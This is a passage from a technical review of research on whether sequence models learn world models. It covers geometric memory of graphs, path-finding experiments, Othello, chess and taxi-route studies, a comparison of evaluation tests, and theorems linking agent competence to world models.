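The city questions all depend on positions, so it isn't surprising that the models learned positions. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, gave their models much less information. Their data are graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges), and each training sequence for learning the graph names just two neighbouring nodes, so no single sequence indicates how far apart other nodes are.

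A circular railway with six stations, A to F, shows the two ways to store such data. In associative memory, every station has an unrelated vector, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for B, and a separate matrix W records which stations are neighbours. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the layout. If Φ(u) is the vector for station u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u is

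associative: f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the geometric version, the stations can be evenly spaced around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.87), C at (−0.5, 0.87), D at (−1, 0) and so on. The score for two stations is then the cosine of the angle between them.

| Station | Steps from A | Associative score | Geometric score | Geometric score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
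| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B or F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C or E | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The associative scores are the same for C and D, because neither is next to A. The geometric scores fall with every step from A, so they encode that D is further away than C, a fact that isn't in any training example.

The plain geometric version also wrongly gives A itself the highest score. A network with more layers can correct this with an alternating pattern, +1 for A, C and E and −1 for B, D and F, that lowers the score of stations with the same sign as A. The last column applies this correction by subtracting half the product of the two stations' signs. Neighbours now score highest, but D scores higher than C, so the scores no longer follow distance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such alternating patterns in many of their networks. The patterns usually disappeared when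 the training data also listed each node as its own neighbour, which made the correction unnecessary.

### Finding a path in one step

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a stored layout is useful by training models on large "path-star" graphs, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model memorises all the edges. It is then given the last node of a path and has to output that path's first node after the centre. It was trained on this task with 75% of the paths and tested on the rest.

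With associative memory, the model would have to look up the node before the end, then the one before that, and so on back to the centre, with no training signal for the intermediate steps. Learning such a chain is thought to become exponentially harder as the path gets longer. With geometric memory, all the nodes on a path can have similar vectors, so the model only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the end node's.

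A transformer and the recurrent network Mamba both learned the task on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes, and were up to 100% accurate on new paths. With 10,000 paths to choose from, random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The first and last nodes of a path had more similar vectors than nodes on different paths. When a model instead received a new graph in each prompt, it did no better than chance, even on very small graphs.

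The success depends on some details of training. On the large graphs, the training data had to include every edge in both directions, and a few blank tokens before the answer sped up learning. Models also did better than chance on graphs where the paths kept branching, though the task was much harder when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

There is fairly good evidence that the models use the layout. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze a transformer's token vectors at their random starting values, it failed to learn the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data. But freezing the vectors also removes trainable parameters, which could explain the failure. A more direct test would be to replace one end node's vector with another's and check whether the model then chooses the other path. A model can also have a layout and still produce inconsistent output,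 as the Manhattan random-walk model did.

### Four explanations that fall short

The layout also appeared in models trained only on edges, though less strongly in the transformer, so a model can learn it without path questions. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned these models to name the first node, accuracy on new paths was briefly high and then collapsed. Training on edges alone had evidently produced a layout that could support path-finding, but the models needed further training to use it.

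The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the networks have no room for a lookup table. They trained networks on four small graphs with the token vectors frozen, which leaves associative storage as the only option in their simplest design, and these networks still memorised every edge. The layout also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that limit how freely a network can fit its data.

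A lookup table also isn't always harder to find than a geometric layout. In wide networks, training found a lookup table in two steps, using vectors of 512 numbers and a high learning rate, while a geometric layout took 100 to 200 steps. But with vectors of 32 numbers, the lookup table took about 500 steps on two of the graphs. Ease of learning might therefore still explain why narrow networks learn geometry, but it can't explain why wide ones do too.

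The last explanation is that a layout takes less information to describe. For a graph with V nodes and E edges, Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate the costs as

associative: E log₂ V bits

geometric: V m log₂ Δ bits

where m is the number of dimensions and Δ is the number of distinguishable positions along each one. The railway has six nodes and six edges. With two dimensions and three positions in each, the lookup table costs 15.5 bits and the layout costs 19. If the table has to store each edge in both directions, its cost doubles to 31 bits and the layout is cheaper. But small graphs produced a layout even when the training data gave each edge in only one direction. The two methods also need parameters of about the same overall size.

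The researchers acknowledge that these arguments are informal and that a subtler measure of simplicity might favour geometry. Their experiments also show that training doesn't always produce a geometric layout. They trained a simple network on a ring of 15 nodes and measured how well its vectors alone separated neighbours from other nodes. A positive score means that the vectors contain the edges. The score was 7.87 when the vectors started with small random values and the learning rate was fairly high. With much larger starting values and a low learning rate, it was −0.75, and the network had learned a pure lookup table. Small starting values gave a geometric layout even at the low rate. One plausible reason is that large random vectors are already distinct enough to serve as labels in a lookup table, so training changes them less.

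### The ring's eigenvectors

To find out where the layout comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed all the middle layers, leaving a model with only the node vectors. This model can't store a lookup table of the usual kind. They found that its vectors line up with certain eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector is a pattern of values on the nodes for which replacing every node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values just multiplies the pattern by a constant, called the eigenvalue.

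The stations' horizontal positions on the circle form such a pattern. B is at 0.5, and its neighbours A and C are at 1 and −0.5, which add up to 0.5, so the eigenvalue is 1. In the alternating pattern, each station with +1 has two neighbours with −1, which add up to −2, so the eigenvalue is −2.

Let V be the matrix of all the node vectors. Each training step changes it by

ΔV = η C V

where η is the learning rate. The matrix C compares the true neighbours with the model's current predictions. If the vectors start out large and unrelated, the model at first predicts that each station is followed by itself. On the ring, C then shrinks each pattern at a rate equal to 2 minus its eigenvalue. The table shows what would remain of each pattern after ten steps if η were 0.1 and these rates stayed the same.

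| Pattern around the ring | Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| One wave (the circle) | 1 | 0.9 | 35% |
| Two waves | −1 | 0.7 | 3% |
| Alternating | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

The constant pattern adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the predictions. As the vectors become more alike, the model's predictions change and the other patterns fade more slowly. The circle stops fading first, so it remains while the finer patterns continue to fade. On this ring, the process stops when the model gives each neighbour a probability of about 0.22 and the station itself 0.39. Deeper networks correct this flaw with the alternating pattern.

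The patterns that survive are the ones that change most gradually from node to node, so they describe the overall shape of a graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave this model vectors of 100 numbers, far more than it needed, but on the ring and on a square grid it used only two dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the reason for the simple layout.

Karkada and colleagues also found that the vectors for the months of the year form a circle, but their training text already contained information about distant pairs of months. The graph experiments show that a list of neighbours can be enough to produce a circle.

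This account of the two-layer model is only partly proved. It assumes, for example, that the eigenvectors barely change during training. It also doesn't explain why deeper networks so often learn a layout when they could store a lookup table. The transformers' layouts were less tidy than the two-layer model's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

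### Making room for a new place

A geometric memory can be harder to update than a lookup table. Suppose the railway opens a new station, G, between F and A. A lookup table needs three changes, which are to remove the link between F and A, add one between F and G, and add one between G and A. On an evenly spaced circle, the angle between stations falls from 60 to about 51 degrees, so nearly every station has to move. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect such dependencies among positions to make a model's knowledge harder to edit or remove.

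That can't explain the failure with Atlantis, because adding its cities didn't move any existing city. The model only had to give the new cities vectors of the same kind as the old ones, and training on distances didn't lead it to do so.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that learns several random facts about each of many subjects, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. Each subject's vector was approximately a sum of the vectors for its answers, and a small network picked out the answer to the question asked. When the researchers replaced the subjects' vectors with suitable ones for a different set of facts, the small network answered correctly without further training. They also proved that the length of the vectors needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

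These vectors do not form a map, because random facts have no overall layout. Each vector holds only the answers about its own subject, so answering a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires much longer vectors, a much larger network or written intermediate steps. But the experiment suggests that the difficulty with Atlantis is more in finding the right vectors than in using them.

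The format of the city names may add to the difficulty. In the work of Ravfogel and colleagues, each subject has its own vector, which can change without affecting any other subject. The city models process each identifier digit by digit, and thousands of cities share the same ten digits, so training has to change the layers that turn digits into a position to add a city. The researchers chose this format because language models also have to handle names made of several tokens. Repeating the Atlantis experiment with a separate token for each city would show how much of the difficulty comes from the names and how much from the distance task.

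## Comparing the cases: data, model size, task structure and choice of test

Nearly all the models trained on streets, orbits, games and grids predict well, but their results on harder tests differ greatly. The table lists the main cases and the strictest test researchers applied to each.

| World | Training data | Model | Next-token accuracy | Strictest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | shortest paths, 120 million tokens | 89 million parameters | about 100% | compression | 0.10 |
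| Manhattan | noisy shortest paths, 1.7 billion tokens | 1.5 billion parameters | about 100% | compression | 0.05 |
| Manhattan | random walks, 4.7 billion tokens | 1.5 billion parameters | about 100% | compression | 0.50 |
| Orbits | 10 million solar systems, 20 billion tokens | 109 million parameters | R² above 0.9999 | fine-tuning to predict force | no simple force law |
| Othello | championship games, 0.13 million | 8 layers | 94.8% | random detours at 10% of moves | 5% of games legal |
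| Othello | random games, 20 million | 8 layers | 99.99% | compression | 0.98 |
| Othello | random games, 20 million | 12 layers | 99.9% | inductive bias probe | 0.70 respecting state, 0.62 distinguishing it |
| Chess | random games, 10 million | 86 million parameters | 99.86% | search for an illegal reply | fails in 97% of games |
| Chess | human games, 16 million | 86 million parameters | 99.85% | the same search after 60 random moves | fails in 86% of games |
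| Line of five positions | random moves, 10 million tokens | transformer | 100% | inductive bias probe | 0.48 respecting state, 0.68 distinguishing it |
| Parity | up to 1 million bit strings | 1 to 16 layers | over 99% (of states) | unusual shares of 1s | accuracy falls |
| Cellular automata | 131,072 rules | 925,000 parameters | – | all 512 cells right under unseen rules | 86% |
| City geometry | 42 million rows, seven tasks | 6 layers | – | learning new cities from distances | only distance answers improve |
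| The Earth | ordinary text | 7 billion parameters | – | probing a continent left out of the probe's training | worse than guessing the average position |

The parity models learned from the true states, so their figure isn't strictly next-token accuracy. Among the others, accuracy is a weak guide to the last column. The championship Othello model and the shortest-paths taxi model differ by five percentage points on the next-token test, but with random detours at 10% of steps, the Othello model completes 5% of games and the taxi model completes 8% of trips.

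### Random data or more data?

In both the Manhattan and Othello studies, the random dataset was far larger than the purposeful one, so the apparent advantage of random data for learning a world model may be partly due to size. The Manhattan random walks have 39 times as many tokens as the shortest paths. Yuan and Søgaard count 23,796,010 random Othello games and 132,588 championship games, a ratio of about 180.

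The model trained on noisy shortest paths offers a partial control. It is the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on more than a third as many tokens, yet its compression score is a tenth as high. When Vafa and colleagues drew the end points of trips evenly from the whole city, 35% of its routes were illegal, compared with 25% for the shortest-paths model and 20% for the random-walk model. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

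Coverage of states doesn't fully explain it either. Manhattan has about 21 million combinations of corner and destination. If the tokens were spread evenly, each combination would appear about 6 times in the shortest paths, 81 times in the noisy paths and 224 times in the random walks. The noisy paths could therefore have covered the states fairly well, though their 50 versions of each trip probably repeat many of the same corners. But they lack variety in how a car reaches a corner, because every route heads efficiently for its destination, while a random walk may loop several times before reaching a corner. A compression test compares different histories that lead to one state, so this variety should matter most. Nobody has tested the idea by keeping the states fixed and varying only the routes to them.

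In Othello, the quantity of data looks more important. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on datasets of several sizes. The table gives the range of illegal predictions for models with no earlier training on text.

| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21–50% | 36–74% |
| 20,000 | 5–18% | 24–38% |
| about 113,000 (all but the test and validation games) | 4–6% | – |
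| 200,000 | – | 14–21% |
| 2 million | – | 8–16% |
| about 23.8 million | – | below 0.1% |

With equal numbers of games, models trained on championship games made fewer errors than models trained on random games. Even 2 million random games gave worse results than 113,000 championship games. The random-game models' near-perfect score therefore depended on having a great many games. The comparison doesn't show that championship games are better for learning the rules, because each model was tested on new games of its own kind, and a legal move is easier to guess in expert play, where a few moves are much more likely than the rest. The obvious next experiment is a detour test on a model trained on only 113,000 random games.

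The chess study comes closer to separating the two factors, because Balogh and Jelasity used random and purposeful datasets of similar sizes with the same model design. The next table orders their ordinary next-token models by number of training tokens. The last column is an estimate from the average length of games against a random opponent.

| Training games | Tokens | Legal moves on test games | Games with an illegal move against a random opponent | Turns per illegal move |
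|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million high-quality | 76 million | 96.4% | 72% | 45 |
| 0.5 million random | 98 million | 96.3% | 61% | 65 |
| 2 million random | 392 million | 99.1% | 30% | 160 |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 1.3 billion | 99.8% | 12% | 210 |
| 10 million random | 2.0 billion | 99.9% | 9% | 570 |
| 16 million human | 2.3 billion | 99.9% | 5% | 510 |

Reliability rises with the number of tokens almost regardless of who played the games. The kind of data matters more from random openings, where the model trained on human games fails much more often. But Balogh and Jelasity didn't test a model trained on random games from positions that strong players reach, so the chess results don't show that random data are better in general. They support the narrower claim that more data make a model more reliable on the kinds of history it has seen, which depend on the source of the data.

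Random data can also cover some cases poorly. The parity models failed on strings with unusual shares of 1s, and one cellular automaton model was unreliable on situations that appeared only once in its input. Good coverage therefore seems to depend on how often the data include each case that the model's method treats separately, such as each count of 1s in the parity models.

### Parameters, layers and repeated training

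The noisy-paths model had 14 times as many tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-paths model, but its compression score was no better, so lack of capacity doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for the Manhattan models. On the random walks, Teoh and colleagues got a higher compression score from a far smaller model that had the same number of layers but had been trained for longer.

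The cellular automata are a more extreme case. A network with 2,600 parameters perfectly continued automata with unseen rules because its design paired each neighbourhood with its outcome. Standard transformers with up to 6.6 million parameters could not do this, and the larger ones trained less reliably. For orbits, a model with 109 million parameters made excellent forecasts, while the models whose activations contained an almost exact force had a short memory and simpler training data.

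Size helps when a small network can't carry out the computation. In chess, a two-layer transformer was much worse than larger ones at reconstructing positions. Combining a long sequence in pairs also takes several layers. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger versions of their models made fewer illegal moves after training on 20,000 Othello games, especially when those games were random.

None of these studies held the training data fixed and measured consistency in one world across a wide range of model sizes. The seating-puzzle tests covered language models from 8 billion parameters upwards, but those models also differed in training data and design. Much larger networks might find faithful solutions where the ones tested didn't.

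### How much the next token reveals

A model has more difficulty telling two states apart when their differences affect only distant tokens. Othello networks represent a disc better when it affects the next move, and networks trained on movement along a line generalise worse between positions that have the same legal moves. This can explain why a model merges distinct states.

It can't explain why a model treats one state as several. The random-walk taxi model separates corners almost perfectly but often makes inconsistent predictions after two routes to the same corner. Next-token training corrects such inconsistencies only when they make a prediction worse, and small differences in probability barely increase the loss. The next-latent objective, which also encourages a compact state, improved compression only modestly.

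A local rule is easier to learn in principle, because the training data has to cover fewer combinations. Every cell in the automata follows the same small table, and Othello's rule for legal moves breaks down into 1,036 patterns. By contrast, the final order of a five-object shuffle can't be worked out from any small part of the shuffle. But locality helped most when researchers built it into the model. A standard transformer has to learn which earlier tokens are neighbours, and training gave an orbit model with a long memory no push towards using two recent positions, because fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions was more accurate.

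Sharing a state among several tasks had a clearer effect. City models trained on two or more kinds of geometry question arranged the cities more similarly than models trained on one kind, and models learned to answer questions about crossing lines only when they also trained on another task. But when the seven-task model later learned new cities from distance questions alone, it didn't place them on its shared map.

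### Showing or hiding the intermediate states

The cases also differ in whether the tokens describe the state or only the actions. Orbit coordinates and rows of cells show much of the state at each step, while with taxi directions and Othello moves the model has to infer it. Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested the effect of this difference in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, keeping the underlying paths the same.

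The basic worlds have 1,024 arbitrarily numbered states and a few actions that obey a rule. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if left leads from state 1 to state 2, right must lead from 2 to 1. The models trained on paths made from 95% of the transitions. The test used the other 5%, all of which follow from the rule and the transitions in the training data.

In next-state training, the model is given each state along a path and predicts the next one. In "compositional" training, it is given only the first state and the actions, but still has to predict each later state. With two-step paths, models trained on next states learned every transition in their training data but performed at chance on the others. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Increasing a transformer from 0.33 million to 10 million parameters didn't help.

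Hiding the intermediate states raised accuracy to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, or one action equals two others in succession. Neither method taught the models that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

One plausible reason for the improvement is that a model can store visible transitions as separate facts, but when the middle state is hidden, it has to use the result of the first action as the starting point for the second. That favours one representation that works for both. In 64% of next-state errors, the model gave the state that a different action would have reached, which also suggests that it had learned a crude substitute for the rule.

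The models were much worse at missing transitions that can only be derived after deriving another missing one. In a world where the order of actions doesn't matter, a transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the directly derivable transitions right, 49% of those needing two rounds of inference and 15% of those needing three. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy on the transitions needing two rounds to 95%.

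The wording of text can have a similar effect. Detkov and Thomson used next-token training to fine-tune language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about people from the public database Wikidata, after changing the people's names. Training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" led to about 1% accuracy on unstated relations. Leaving out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", led to 73% on grandparents and 45% on predecessors and successors. The grandparent result is partly due to wording, because the second sentence almost states the answer. In an equivalent abstract world, removing paths that almost state the answer lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. Neither wording taught the models to infer children from parents.

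These results may help explain why Othello models represent the board so readily, since a list of moves hides every intermediate position. But the comparison is loose, because Detkov and Thomson gave their models the hidden states as targets, whereas Othello and taxi models get only later actions. The taxi models were also inconsistent even though their data hid the street corners.

### When competence requires a world model

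Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that broad enough competence implies a world model. Their agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as visiting one place and then another, or a choice between sequences. The proof assumes that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

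The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter can then recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

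|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to move forward on a slippery floor succeeds 70% of the time. The experimenter gives it the goal of either pressing A and then succeeding at most k times in ten attempts, or pressing B and then succeeding more than k times. With k = 6, B is better, because the chance of more than six successes is 0.65. With k = 7, A is better, because the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62. The experimenter can infer from the point at which the robot switches buttons that its success rate is roughly 0.6 to 0.7, and bets with more attempts give a finer estimate. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101.

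The bound is useless for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must meet on the next step, its choices give no information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average at long goals.

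*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin between A and B and still meet the condition. The paper also covers agents that can't see the full state, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. However, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes adds that the result for hidden states might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

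Low next-token loss doesn't meet these assumptions. The loss is an average over the training distribution, whereas the theorem requires a guarantee for each of the goals it uses. This difference matters especially in a deterministic world, where P is always 0 or 1 and the right-hand side of the formula is therefore zero for any n above 1. A qualifying agent must then encode every transition exactly, but an agent that always fails at even one of the necessary goals has δ = 1 and doesn't qualify.

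The taxi models resemble goal-directed agents because they receive a destination. But reaching a destination is a single sub-goal, and a model trained on shortest paths often fails to reach it after a forced turn. Othello doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because discs never leave the board, so no move can restore an earlier position.

Even when the theorem applies, it is about what an experimenter can recover from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show the agent uses a world model to plan.

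### What each test can miss

The tests of trained models also measure different things, and several pairs of them give conflicting results in the same world.

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss | Conflict in one world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token test | illegal top predictions on typical histories | confusion between states with the same legal tokens; rare errors | Manhattan shortest paths: about 100%, but 0.10 on compression |
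| Probe | information about the state in the activations | whether the model uses that information | Manhattan random walks: 99% of locations, but 0.50 on compression |
| Intervention | whether a represented state affects the output | second copies of the information; errors elsewhere in the computation | Chess: edits work in the middle layers but not in the last |
| Compression | different continuations after equivalent histories | failure to separate states; the score also depends on a threshold | Othello random games: 0.98, but 0.70 for respecting state |
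| Distinction | failure to separate states | inconsistent treatment of one state | Manhattan random walks: 0.99 and 1.00, but 0.50 on compression |
| Detours | failure after unusual legal steps | errors that random or unlikely steps seldom reach | Chess random games: 52% failure with the least likely moves, 97% with a search |
| Search for an illegal reply | the existence of errors that ordinary samples rarely contain | whether the board or the rules are at fault; it can't prove that no errors exist | Chess random games: 99.86% legal on test games, but 97% failure |
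| Inductive bias probe and other fine-tuning tests | whether the model extrapolates by the state on a new task | information that fine-tuning erases | Orbits: force correlation of 0.91 before fine-tuning and 0.05 after |
| Exact continuation | small errors that spoil a long prediction | how close a failed prediction was | Cellular automata: 96% of cells, but 19% of continuations |

The orbit results in the table come from a repeat of the original experiment, and the Othello scores come from two different networks. In most of the other conflicts, the conflicting results come from the same model.

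Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because some tests give a model many more chances to fail than others. Rare errors probably explain much of the gap between test results, both in chess and for the taxi model trained on random walks.

They don't account for the shortest-paths model, which often fails after a single detour. The random-walk model handles frequent detours, so calling both models "incoherent" hides a practical difference between them.

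Probes and fine-tuning tests also conflict because, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out, several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the model uses.

### Evidence that the difference matters later

A better world model should make it easier to learn new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that models that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that depend on the state.

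Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested this more directly with 2 × 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 × 3 Rubik's Cubes. Transformers learned to predict the moves of a shortest solution to a scrambled cube. Some also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either before learning to predict solutions or at the same time. Reinforcement learning then trained all the models further by sampling several attempts at each cube and rewarding those that solved it.

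Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the models with colour training than from the ordinary models. When their internal representation of the cube was replaced with that of a different cube, the colour-trained models also more often chose moves that suited the new one. After reinforcement learning, they solved more cubes, especially hard ones. The models that learned colours and moves together are the best evidence, because they were trained on the same solutions as the ordinary models and differed only in the added objective.

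Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 models for each cube size, varying only the amount of earlier colour training. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the seven models with the least accurate probes raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. They give reasons for excluding those models, but the result for the large cube depends heavily on that choice. Models with more colour training also had more training overall, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of the model's internal representation of the cube. When the total amount of data for colour and move training was fixed, the best split gave only about an eighth to colour training.

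*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a less favourable result in two interactive text environments. It compared training agents on correct observations, on mismatched observations and on random rewards. Training on correct observations greatly improved the agents' predictions but had much less effect on how many tasks they completed. In reinforcement learning, when the agents wrote their actions freely, those trained on correct observations solved the fewest tasks of the three main groups. Random rewards led agents to consider a wider range of actions and get stuck in loops less often, so some benefits that seem to come from a better world model may come from the extra training itself.

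The two studies may differ because their models receive different information. A cube solver does not receive the cube's new state after each move, so it has to track the colours itself, while an agent in an interactive environment can read the result of its last action.
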